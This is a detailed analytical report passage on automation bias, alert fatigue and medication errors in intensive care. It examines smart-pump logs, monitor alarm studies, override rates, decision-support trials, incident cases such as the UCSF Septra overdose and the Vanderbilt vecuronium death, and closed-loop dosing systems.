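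The Berlin figure of 0.05% covers only doses that triggered a warning, so it isn't the share of infusions that contained an error either. Some of the 717 doses may have been intentional, and a wrong dose within the limits triggered no warning. The ten-hospital study found far more errors mainly because its observers compared each infusion with the doctor's order and hospital policy.

### Wrong selections inside the library

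Bedside observation also reveals selection errors that compliance figures do not show. In the Irish children's unit, pumps sent their readings to the patient's record, but nurses still programmed them by hand. A research pharmacist compared 1,023 infusions with their electronic orders. The researchers found 16 programming errors and reported them as 0.32% of 4,997 opportunities for error, but most of those opportunities concerned other tasks, such as documentation. The rate was 1.6% as a share of infusions.

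In 12 of the 16 cases, the nurse had chosen the wrong drug or fluid entry. Staff had bypassed the library unnecessarily 11 times, so the two problems were about equally common in a unit with almost perfect compliance. Most of the wrong selections made little difference to the patient, but in one, a nurse programmed paracetamol as a bag of fluid, and the child received the dose over 70 minutes instead of 15. In a separate error, staff set a pump for a syringe of heparin, an anticlotting drug, at twice its actual strength, so the child briefly received half the intended dose.

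Wrong selections were more frequent in an American neonatal unit described in IVTeam's *Smart infusion pumps in the neonatal intensive care unit*. Observers found 130 errors in 905 drug administrations. The most common error was choosing the wrong library entry, at 5.3 per 100 administrations, compared with 0.6 for a wrong dose. None of the errors caused identifiable harm.

Staff can also choose the right drug in the wrong profile. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* summarises two audits at a hospital that had recently introduced smart pumps. Nurses used the library for 99.6% of drug infusions in both audits, but the profile was wrong in 3% of infusions in the first and 4% in the second. Measured by library use alone, nearly all of these infusions would count as compliant, even though a pump set to the wrong profile may apply limits meant for a different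 group of patients.

### Why the logs miss them

A pump log typically records the drug name, concentration, rate, warnings and the time of each action, according to *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. The drug name is the one the nurse selected, and the pump cannot test what is in the syringe. If a nurse selects noradrenaline but the syringe contains adrenaline, the log shows a compliant noradrenaline infusion with no warnings, just as it would if the syringe contained noradrenaline. By contrast, if the nurse bypasses the drug library, the log clearly shows an infusion in basic mode.

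Wrong selections are detectable in the logs when somebody corrects them. Waterson, who works for the pump's manufacturer, and colleagues searched the Riyadh logs for infusions that a user had cancelled and quickly replaced with another drug. They found 10,017 in a year, or about one for every 105 infusions programmed through the library. The correction took 27 seconds on average. Some of these replacements may not have been corrections of mistakes, since a doctor can change an order while a nurse is programming the pump.

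The number of corrections can't show how many wrong selections staff missed. The logs would look the same if staff caught 90% of their wrong selections and missed about 1,100 that year, or caught half and missed about 10,000. A rise in corrections could mean that nurses are making more mistakes or that they are checking more carefully.

To find uncorrected errors, observers need to check the pump against an independent source, such as the order and the syringe label. Bedside observers can still miss an error if the syringe contains the wrong concentration but is labelled with the right one. When they do find a wrong entry, they usually can't tell why it went unnoticed. The nurse may have assumed the entry was correct because the pump gave no alert, or may have misread the label and would have made the same mistake with an older pump. None of these observational studies recorded whether nurses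 compared the label with the screen, so they show the conditions for automation bias but not how often it occurred.

Sending the electronic order directly to the pump removes most of the manual selection. IVTeam's *smart iv pumps and dose error reduction* reports a study of several hospitals in which this reduced administration errors by 16%. Of 149 administration and documentation errors, 115 occurred with manual programming and 34 with automatic programming, but the risk of either method can't be calculated without the number of infusions in each group. Automatic programming can enter the correct drug, dose and concentration while the syringe contains something else, and a nurse who no longer types the settings has one less reason to read the label.

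## Alerts and alarms in working units

Warnings in intensive care come from bedside monitors and ordering software as well as pump limits. Staff dismiss most of these warnings, but they can still show automation bias if they miss a problem because no warning came.

### Why most alerts can be false

If a problem is rare, even a fairly accurate alert will usually be wrong. Suppose that 1% of patients have the problem and that the alert has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. This means it goes off for 90% of the patients who have the problem and stays silent for 90% of those who don't. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

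| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No problem | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alerts are true, or one in twelve. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because only 10 of 109 alerts would be true. Raising specificity to 99% would make nearly half of alerts true.

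Ignoring many of these alerts can be reasonable. If each takes five minutes to investigate, staff would spend nine hours finding nine problems. An hour per problem is a good use of time if the problem is collapsing blood pressure, but not if it is an out-of-date form. Investigating is worthwhile only if finding one real problem justifies twelve investigations. A quick look takes much less effort, so it can be worthwhile even when a full investigation is not. A nurse who hears a pressure alarm, sees a normal arterial trace and carries on has checked the alarm, although an observer might record it as ignored.

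People also have good reason to assume that a patient doesn't have the problem when the same alert doesn't go off. Of the 892 patients with no alert, 891 don't have it. Someone who makes that assumption will be right 99.9% of the time, but will miss one in ten of the patients who have the problem.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a study outside intensive care, found that only 28 of 382 reviewed medication alerts were clinically relevant, about one in 14. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts overall was probably higher.

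### Monitor alarms from 461 patients

The most detailed count of monitor alarms comes from Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. About 85% were silent text messages. The rest were audible and averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

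Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using the stored heart tracings and other signals such as arterial pressure, and judged 88.8% to be false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recording leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

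The false alarm rate varied widely with the type of alarm. It was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, 67% for asystole, in which it stops beating, and 97% for a slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia. It may therefore be sensible for a nurse to run to a ventricular fibrillation alarm but only glance at one for ventricular bradycardia.

Many true alarms also needed no treatment. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. But all 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Staff therefore can't safely dismiss these alarms as a group, even though few are urgent.

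Some of the excess alarms came from how staff had set the monitors. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, above the hospital's default alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced about 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising it to 150, as Drew and colleagues suggest, would have removed many of these alarms, but the monitor would then not have alerted staff to a rise to 145.

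Later evidence suggests the problem has persisted. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews. These figures include true alarms that needed no response, so they are not directly comparable with the 88.8%.

The San Francisco study can't show how often the monitors missed a real problem, because the reviewers judged only alarms that had gone off. A monitor may also be quiet because prolonged interference has suspended its heart rhythm checks. The monitor sounds a warning when this happens, but there were nearly 800,000 technical alarms of all kinds that month. If a nurse silences the warning without fixing the cause, the absence of a rhythm alarm doesn't show that the patient's rhythm is normal.

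*Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes a children's high-dependency unit where observers saw nurses set alarm limits to very high or low values, or turn alarms off, to reduce the beeping. A colleague who took over without checking the settings could easily assume that a patient was stable because no alarm was sounding.

### Overridden medication alerts

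A group in Boston has studied whether prescribers in intensive care are right to override medication alerts. In the first study, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), the group looked back at more than 47,000 overridden alerts and found that the vast majority of the overrides were appropriate. They identified seven adverse drug events (injuries from a drug), which were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

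*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined high-dose alerts in six adult units. The software showed an alert when a dose was at least 5% above the maximum in a commercial database that had not been adapted for intensive care. Prescribers overrode 1,418 of 1,525 alerts (93%). Using criteria agreed in advance, two reviewers judged 1,259 of the overrides appropriate (88.8%) and 159 inappropriate.

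Continuous infusions accounted for 30% of the overrides, and the reviewers considered all but three of those appropriate. Many of the alerts were for doses that followed the hospital's guidelines. Insulin infusions alone produced 262 alerts that prescribers were right to override.

The 88.8% figure overstates how discerning the prescribers were. They accepted only 107 alerts. Even if all of those were valid, prescribers overrode 159 of the 266 alerts that deserved a response (60%). Their overrides were usually appropriate mainly because most of the alerts were poor.

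Little harm followed, partly because few of the inappropriate orders reached a patient. Staff gave the drug after 63% of appropriate overrides but only 13% of inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught many of the errors. If staff had given the drug as often after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones, about 100 inappropriate orders would have reached patients instead of 20. A hospital that removed these later checks because overrides seemed harmless could see more harm even if prescribers behaved the same way.

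| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 1,259 | 159 |
| Drug given | 791 | 20 |
| Adverse drug events | 10 | 1 |
| Events per 100 overrides where the drug was given | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Events per 100 overrides | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The paper describes a fourfold increase in risk after inappropriate overrides, but the increase depends on one patient, who became confused while taking an antibiotic at too high a dose for their damaged kidneys. It gives a p-value below 0.001, but Fisher's exact test, the method it names, gives about 0.24 on these counts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

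Wong's group found better evidence of harm in another study, which covered five types of alert. They judged about four in five overrides appropriate. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that the study found 16.5 definite or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For alerts about kidney function, the rates were 30.8 and 0. Because the study was observational, it can't show that heeding the alerts would have prevented all of the additional events, but it suggests that a few important warnings were mixed in with the many that prescribers were right to dismiss.

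### What trials of decision support found

*Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* (Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether alerts improve care for 6,480 patients on the general medical wards of an Italian hospital. The software applied 262 rules, mostly about medicines, to every patient's record. Doctors saw the resulting reminders for a randomly chosen half of the patients. For the other half, the software recorded the reminders without showing them, so that the two groups could be compared.

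Doctors resolved 38.0% of the problems when they saw the reminders and 33.7% when they didn't. Without a control group, an auditor would have credited the software with the full 38%, although doctors would have resolved most of those problems without the reminders.

The 4.4-point difference is a share of reminders, not patients, although the paper says the reminders changed practice in about 4 of 100 patients. Doctors resolved an average of 1.69 problems per patient with reminders and 1.45 without, or about one more for every four patients. The paper doesn't report how many patients had their care changed.

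The reminders had no clear effect on deaths. In the reminder group, 5.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 6.2% in the other group, and the median stay was eight days in both. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths, and few of the reminders concerned life-threatening problems. The same doctors treated patients in both groups and may have applied what they learned from the reminders to patients in the other group, which would make the software look less useful than it was.

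Moja and colleagues found no sign that the reminders lost their effect over 14 months. This agrees with Ancker's finding that acceptance of new reminders did not steadily decline. But the reminders in Moja's Italian study did not interrupt doctors' work, so the result may not apply to alerts that do.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other decision support. In eight trials, the tools improved at least one measure of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Most of the ten trials showed no consistent benefit to patients, but two tools reduced deaths, a model that predicts sepsis and an early-warning system based on machine learning.

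Improving at least one measure is an easy standard to meet if a trial has many. With five independent measures, a useless system has about a 12% chance of significantly improving at least one. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain eight successes in ten, although failed trials may have gone unpublished. Munoz and colleagues also found that the trials often did not fully report how clinicians interacted with the AI. If a system fails to help patients, readers may be unable to tell whether staff ignored good advice, followed bad advice or already had the information it provided.

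The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* covers medication alerts across health care. It finds moderately strong evidence that they reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they reduce injuries. It lists both alert fatigue and overdependence on alerts among the unintended consequences. Most studies measured either benefits or harms, so the net effect is hard to estimate.

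### What interviews suggest about silence

No study of a working unit seems to have measured how often staff take a quiet monitor as a sign that a patient is well. Interviews provide some evidence, but they show what staff remember and believe, not how often they make errors.

The 20 Australian junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* worked in hospitals but not specifically in intensive care. They described failing to notice alerts, recognising them by their layout and clicking through them automatically. Some became more careful after making a mistake. One said that when nothing had gone wrong for a long time, "your brain kind of becomes complacent again". This matches the self-reinforcing complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey described.

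Another doctor wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood results were ready, because doctors spend so much effort keeping track of them. With a reliable alert of this kind, doctors could sensibly stop checking for results and take silence to mean that they weren't ready. If the alert then failed, an abnormal potassium level could go unread for hours. The interviews did not test this, but the example shows how a useful alert can replace the check that would reveal its failure. The same doctor said that current alerts were too ineffective to rely on.

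For *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 intensive care nurses at a hospital in Hangzhou, China. The nurses described watching the monitor constantly when a patient was unstable, even while doing other work, because they feared missing a change. When they mentioned silence, they meant the silence after a patient died. Their accounts are evidence against the idea that nurses generally find a quiet monitor reassuring, at least with their sickest patients.

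The nurses also said that alarms kept interrupting tasks before they could finish them. This suggests another way that silence could lead to omission errors. A nurse who spends the night answering alarms may not get round to checking a patient whose alarms are silent, even without assuming that the patient is safe. Several nurses asked for systems that would analyse trends and suppress minor alarms. Such systems would reduce interruptions, but staff would depend more on them to suppress only the alarms that could safely go unheard.

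Zhu, Wei and colleagues interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in south-west China for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*. One nurse said that new colleagues might not realise an alarm was sounding right beside them, while others described new nurses stopping whatever they were doing to respond to any alarm. With experience, nurses learned to tell from the sound which device was alarming and how urgent it was.

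### Why override rates measure neither problem

Clinicians can constantly override alerts and still make omission errors, because the two can involve different patients or different moments in one patient's care. A doctor who has come to rely on the software to check doses can correctly dismiss twenty dose alerts in a morning and then miss an overdose that triggered no alert.

Clinicians can also dismiss one automated warning while relying on another. Prescribers in the Boston study of high doses gave a reason for only 23% of their overrides, most often "Will monitor". If a doctor overrides an alert about a sedative for this reason, the patient's safety depends on somebody noticing the drug's effects. If staff then wait for the bedside monitor to sound an alarm, they are treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is safe.

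The override rate can't distinguish good practice from either problem. Suppose that three units each have the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, including the one whose problem triggers no alert:

| Unit | Alerts overridden | True alerts acted on | Patient with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assess every alert and also check patients without one | 99 of 108 (92%) | 9 of 9 | Found |
| Staff assess every alert but rely on silence | 99 of 108 (92%) | 9 of 9 | Missed |
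| Staff accept nine alerts at random and rely on silence | 99 of 108 (92%) | About 1 of 9 | Missed |

All three units have the same override rate, but the third has a serious problem with alert fatigue, and clinicians in both the second and third make the omission error. Response times don't distinguish the units either, because a fast dismissal may be careless or may come from someone who recognised the alert at once. The Australian interview study recommends asking clinicians about their experience as well as using system data. Asking them could help to identify fatigue, but they can't report a problem they never noticed.

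*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* warns against treating a fall in audible alarms as an improvement in how well nurses watch over patients. Fewer alarms don't prove that a unit has become safer, because turning alarms off would also reduce their number.

None of the main studies of alerts in working hospitals searched for problems that the system had missed, so none could show whether staff had missed them too. The San Francisco reviewers examined alarms that had sounded, the Boston reviewers examined alerts that prescribers had overridden, and the Italian trial counted problems that the software had detected.

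Such a search takes a lot of work. In the example, a hospital that thoroughly checked a random 100 of the 892 patients without an alert would have an 89% chance of finding nothing wrong.

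## Incident reports and recurring error patterns

Some problems that software fails to flag are discovered anyway, because they harm a patient or a colleague notices them. Staff then write an incident report, which goes to the hospital and often to a state or national agency. Unlike override rates, these reports can show how an error passed between people and machines before it reached the patient. However, they are poor evidence of how often errors happen, and they rarely establish whether automation bias was the cause.

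### What the reports can show

Pennsylvania has one of the largest collections of incident reports, because state law requires health-care facilities to report every event that harmed a patient or could have done so. *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025* (Ro, 2026) counted 303 serious medication errors and 46,380 lesser ones. High-alert drugs such as insulin were involved in 47.2% of the serious errors and 14.6% of the others. About 2.1% of reported errors with high-alert drugs were therefore serious, compared with 0.4% of those with other drugs.

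That comparison covers only the errors that somebody noticed and reported:

reports = errors × share noticed × share of those reported

The number of incident reports depends on how often staff report errors as well as how many they make. A hospital's 30 reports could represent 30% of 100 errors or 3% of 1,000. In April 2015, Pennsylvania added a question to its reporting form about whether health information technology had caused or contributed to the event. *Medication Errors Attributed to Health Information Technology* (Lawes and Grissinger, 2017) reports that the number of medication errors linked to technology rose from 274 in the second quarter of that year to 397 in the fourth. This 45% increase probably came from staff getting used to the question, since hospital software is unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in six months.

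Lawes and Grissinger analysed the 889 such reports from the first half of 2016. The error reached the patient in 615 of them and caused harm in eight. Twenty-one reports described a total of 26 alerts that had appeared, and only three of those alerts changed what the clinician did. These figures don't give an override rate, because when an alert stops an error there is often nothing to report. In one case, a doctor reordering a patient's home medicines ignored the maximum-dose warnings and prescribed 65,610 mg of aspirin, or 810 tablets. The order then went to a pharmacist for approval, and the doctor corrected it to one tablet.

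Another 26 reports mentioned that no alert had appeared. Lawes and Grissinger take this as a sign that clinicians depend on alerts. One patient, for example, was given oral paracetamol about an hour after an intravenous dose, and the reporter noted that the computer had given no warning. The reporter evidently thought it should have. But whoever gave the second dose may not have known about the first, and could have made the same mistake with a paper chart.

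Incident reports rarely establish automation bias because they seldom record what the clinician checked and can't show what the clinician would have done without the machine. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that most reporting systems don't even record which software was in use or which steps the user took.

### A published case of over-reliance

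The best-known analysis of over-reliance on technology in medication incidents, ISMP Canada's *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016), is based on one report about a single patient in a Canadian national database. ISMP Canada's American sister organisation, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, retold the case in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*.

A doctor prescribed Dilantin, a brand of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin, for an elderly patient. A pharmacy worker typed "dil" into the pharmacy computer, was interrupted, then came back and selected diltiazem, a heart drug, at the same 300 mg dose. The ward's handwritten entry on the medication record was correct, and a nurse had checked it against the doctor's order. The nurse who went to the dispensing cabinet saw that its screen did not match the record, trusted the screen and gave the diltiazem.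 By morning, the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

ISMP attributes both mistakes to automation bias. That explanation fits the nurse's error well, because the nurse had the correct information in view but relied on the machine's instead. It would fit less well if the nurse assumed that the doctor had changed the order, which the published account doesn't rule out. The pharmacy error looks more like a slip after an interruption than automation bias, because the computer offered a list of names without recommending any of them.

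No incident series seems to count errors caused by over-reliance. The Pennsylvania reports cover technology problems of every kind, including outages and confusing screens. Staff may also see little connection between incidents and technology. In *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, 85% of the 485 medication incidents that one hospital's staff reported over five months were unrelated to its electronic prescribing system.

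*Technology Failures* (2024), a newsletter from the Patient Safety Authority, which runs the Pennsylvania database, collects cases in which reliance on technology played a part. In one, a new nurse who had trained only with insulin pens had to give 28 units of insulin from a vial. The nurse scanned the vial, entered the correct dose and then injected the whole vial from a 10 mL syringe. At the usual strength of 100 units per mL, that is 1,000 units, nearly 36 times the dose. The patient spent three days in intensive care and recovered. Inexperience explains the choice of syringe. The scan may have reassured the nurse, but it could confirm only that the drug was right, not the amount in the syringe.

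### The San Francisco overdose of 2013

The best-documented case of this kind happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), on an ordinary children's ward rather than in intensive care. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease had come in for a colonoscopy and needed one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) reports that he received 39, while other accounts put the number at 38½. Most of the published detail comes from Robert Wachter, a senior doctor there who interviewed those involved for a book.

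The error developed as follows:

1. A pharmacist asked the resident doctor to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one tablet.
2. She typed 160. The software kept the unit from the earlier order, which was mg/kg, as Patricia Salber explains in her review of the book, *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (2015). The order became 160 mg for every kilogram of body weight.
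3. The software flagged the dose as too high. The doctor went ahead, having heard from colleagues that she should "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019).
4. A robot, not a pharmacist, picked and packed the tablets.
5. The nurse thought the dose looked large. She considered asking the nurse in charge, who was busy, and decided against it.
6. She scanned the barcode, which confirmed the number of tablets, and the boy swallowed them all.

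Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, though he survived. If software reads a dose in mg as mg/kg, it multiplies the intended dose by the patient's weight in kilograms, so a boy given 38½ tablets instead of one must have weighed about 38.5 kg. The same error would have led to an order for 70 tablets for a 70 kg adult.

The evidence for automation bias is strongest at the barcode scan. *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (GBH, 2016) describes a nurse who doubted a dose, scanned the first tablet and gave the drug. The scanner compared the tablets with the order, so it could not detect an error in the order itself. The hospital had encouraged the belief that the scan checked more than this. When it announced its robot, UCSF (2011) said bedside scanning verified that the medication was the correct dosage for the patient.

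The nurse also had reasons unrelated to the computer for accepting the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. Deference to the scan probably helped settle her doubt, but she recalled her reasoning only after she knew the outcome.

Causes other than automation bias explain the earlier steps better. The order was wrong because of the unit setting, and the doctor dismissed the warning because of alert fatigue, which is the opposite of trusting the machine. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* attributes the error to everyone trusting the electronic record, but it also describes the record flagging the dose repeatedly, and people discounted those warnings while trusting the order.

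Staffing also mattered. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), a surgeon's summary of the hospital's investigation, lists a nurse working on an unfamiliar ward, a busy pharmacy prone to distractions and a culture that may have discouraged questions. The nurse might well have stopped if a colleague had been available to ask. The surgeon also argues that a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets by hand would have questioned them. This is plausible, and it suggests that the robot removed a safety check that nobody had listed.

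### The Vanderbilt death of 2017

The second case involved a neurological intensive care patient, although the error happened in the radiology department. The official account is *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a 56-page inspection document from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that pays for much hospital care.

A patient entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 24 December 2017 with bleeding around the brain. Two days later, staff took her for a scan. A doctor ordered 2 mg of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, because she was claustrophobic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. A nurse instead took vecuronium from an automated dispensing cabinet. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.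 ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors* reports that the patient was then left unattended and her heart stopped. Staff restarted it too late to save her brain, and she died the next day.

According to press coverage of the nurse's later prosecution, she typed "VE" at the cabinet and did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it as midazolam. She then used the override, which gives access to drugs a pharmacist has not approved for the patient, typed the same letters and selected vecuronium. She missed warnings that it was a paralysing agent. She also had to mix it from powder, although Versed comes as a liquid.

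This case looks less like automation bias than the San Francisco case. The cabinet did not recommend vecuronium, and the nurse continued despite its warnings. She may have assumed that the drug in the drawer was the right one because the machine had supplied it, which would be a kind of commission error. But people also pick up the wrong vial from an open shelf, and the published accounts don't show which kind of mistake she made.

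The cabinet's search failed on a common brand name, which was poor design and made the override the obvious next step. The nurse said that overrides were part of everyday practice at the hospital. If so, the override screen had stopped working as a warning long before that day. Of 583 events involving overridden technology that Pennsylvania facilities reported in 2013 and 2014, 77% concerned dispensing cabinets, according to PPAHS's *Overriding Technology May Impact Patient Safety* (2016). The nurse was also talking to a trainee while she used the cabinet. Distraction could explain the wrong selection, but it is a weaker explanation for why she didn't then notice the error from the label or the powder. Nothing that happened at the cabinet explains why nobody watched the patient afterwards, when monitoring might have revealed the error in time.

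The death also shows how a serious error can go unrecorded. WBIR, a Tennessee television station, reported that a Vanderbilt doctor appeared to have told the medical examiner that the patient died of bleeding and that talk of a medication error was "hearsay". According to allnurses' *Nurse Gives Lethal Dose of Vecuronium Instead of Versed*, federal inspectors did not investigate until October 2018 because nobody had reported the death to them when it happened.

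### Patterns that recur

CRICO's *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who arrived at a rehabilitation centre with paperwork listing ten times the right dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The pharmacist saw a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, overrode it and, against the centre's policy, did not phone the doctor. The patient died. *How Can We Improve Patient Safety?* describes a three-week-old premature baby who received 12 times the right dose of the antibiotic vancomycin. His parents said the bag carried another patient's label.

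| Pattern | How the error continues | Example | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong selection accepted downstream | One person picks the wrong item, and the next trusts the screen that displays it | Diltiazem given for Dilantin | Compare the screen with the doctor's order |
| Silence taken as safety | No alert appears, so nobody looks for a problem | Second dose of paracetamol within about an hour | Read the record of doses already given |
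| Warning dismissed by habit | Staff treat a true warning like the many false ones | Tenfold digoxin dose | Phone the prescriber |
| Match mistaken for a correct dose | A scan agrees with a wrong order, or checks the drug but not the amount | 39 antibiotic tablets; a whole vial of insulin | Judge the dose itself against the patient |
| Correct data for the wrong patient | The drug and dose suit somebody else | Vancomycin from another patient's bag | Match the label to the wristband |
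| Undetected device malfunction | The screen shows the set rate, but the pump delivers another | Low blood pressure from a failing syringe pump | Compare the volume left with the volume expected |

Some examples fit their rows more clearly than others. The pharmacist may have overridden the digoxin warning because they trusted the doctor, not out of habit, and the vancomycin account includes no mention of an automated check that staff could have relied on. The paracetamol case belongs under silence only if the person giving the second dose was counting on an alert.

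The absence of an alert can also mean that the system has stopped working. During an unplanned computer outage described by the Patient Safety Authority, a hospital kitchen lost access to allergy records and had no procedure for managing without them. It sent a fruit salad to a patient who could not speak and had a recorded allergy to strawberries. A care assistant who did not know of the allergy fed it to the patient, who stopped breathing and needed intensive care.

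### Pumps that malfunction

A pump can fail even when the nurse has programmed it correctly. Ziaudeen and colleagues cite case reports of dangerously low blood pressure after the driving pressure in a syringe pump suddenly dropped. If this happens during a noradrenaline infusion, the patient's blood pressure falls while the screen still shows 5.25 mL an hour, so the nurse reasonably concludes that the patient is getting worse. Raising the rate may bring the blood pressure back up for a while, which would seem to confirm that conclusion.

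The syringe itself provides an independent check:

volume delivered = starting volume − volume left

At 5.25 mL an hour, a pump should deliver 21 mL in four hours. If a 50 mL syringe still holds 40 mL after that time, the pump has delivered less than half of what it should have at the rate shown on the screen.

West and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in IVTeam's *Principles of infusion pump safety*, investigated malfunctions on a much larger scale, in pumps across a large group of American hospitals. Staff had reported that some pumps delivered too much or too little and that upstream occlusion alarms, which signal a blockage between the fluid bag and the pump, would not clear. The team counted 112,875 occlusion events for 389,604 infusion starts over six months.

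West and colleagues call this a failure rate of 29%, but one infusion can produce several alarms, so the share of infusions affected could be much lower. Some alarms may also have signalled real blockages. The team tested pumps on the bench, scanned the tubing to measure its walls and removed faulty pumps from use. Their work prompted a national recall, and the researchers say they prevented serious harm to patients. The cause was still under investigation when the paper appeared.

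The repeated alarms made the trouble obvious, but they could also cause alarm fatigue and lead a nurse to miss a real blockage. Delivery that is too fast or too slow is harder to notice if the pump shows the programmed rate and sounds no alarm. The hospitals found the problem because staff reported their suspicions and engineers tested the equipment. A unit whose staff assumed the screen was right would have had fewer reports to investigate.

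### Incidents involving AI advice

None of these incident series documents a case in which AI advice harmed an intensive care patient, but this is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Ro's analysis of the 2025 Pennsylvania reports does not count AI as a separate cause, and if a doctor followed a bad recommendation from a chatbot, the form might record only that the doctor ordered the wrong dose.

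ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology, included AI chatbots among its top ten technology hazards for 2026, according to ISMP's news page. The list reflects ECRI's judgement about risk, not a count of injuries. To find out whether AI advice contributed to an error, investigators would need a record of what the software recommended and whether the clinician saw it before deciding. If the hospital did not save the recommendation at the time, investigators can't recover it from a later report.

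## Trials of systems that adjust drugs by themselves

Closed-loop systems change the dose without confirmation from staff. In small randomised trials, they have kept blood pressure and blood glucose closer to target than staff did by hand. But most of these trials lasted only hours or days and had researchers close by, so they provide little evidence about how well a busy nurse would supervise the system or notice that it had failed.

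### How a closed loop works

Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, describe a system that a French intensive care unit used for patients with septic shock, the dangerously low blood pressure that sepsis can cause. It worked like this:

1. A bedside monitor, the sensor, measured mean arterial pressure every ten seconds.
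2. The doctor set a target, usually 65 to 75 mmHg.
3. Every seven minutes, a computer applied a control rule to the pressure and its recent change, and calculated a new rate of noradrenaline.
4. A syringe pump connected to the computer switched to that rate.
5. Limits kept each change to 20%. If the rate was above 1 mg an hour, two 20% changes in a row set off an alarm, and a clinician had to assess the patient and approve the change.
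6. As a fallback, an alarm sounded if the computer became disconnected, and doctors could take over at any time.

The control rule used fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp cut-offs with degrees. It might treat a pressure of 63 as partly low and partly normal and blend the responses to each, so the dose changes smoothly. Other systems use a model of the patient to predict the effect of each possible dose.

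### When the sensor reads too low

The French system filtered out bad readings by taking the median of the 42 measurements from each seven-minute period. If someone flushes the line and spoils ten of them, the median barely moves, but the filter can't correct for a badly placed sensor, which spoils all 42. For example, each centimetre that the sensor sits too high relative to the patient's heart lowers the reading by about 0.74 mmHg, so at 20 cm too high, a true pressure of 70 mmHg appears as 55.

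The controller therefore raises the dose. A 70 kg patient on 0.1 micrograms/kg/minute receives 0.42 mg an hour, well below the 1 mg an hour at which a clinician had to approve large changes. If the controller made the largest permitted increase every seven minutes, the dose would reach about 0.21 micrograms/kg/minute after 28 minutes, still below that threshold.

The patient's pressure would probably rise before then, and the reading would rise with it. The controller would settle when the monitor showed about 70, although the true pressure would be about 85. No pressure alarm would sound, and the chart would show the pressure as well controlled.

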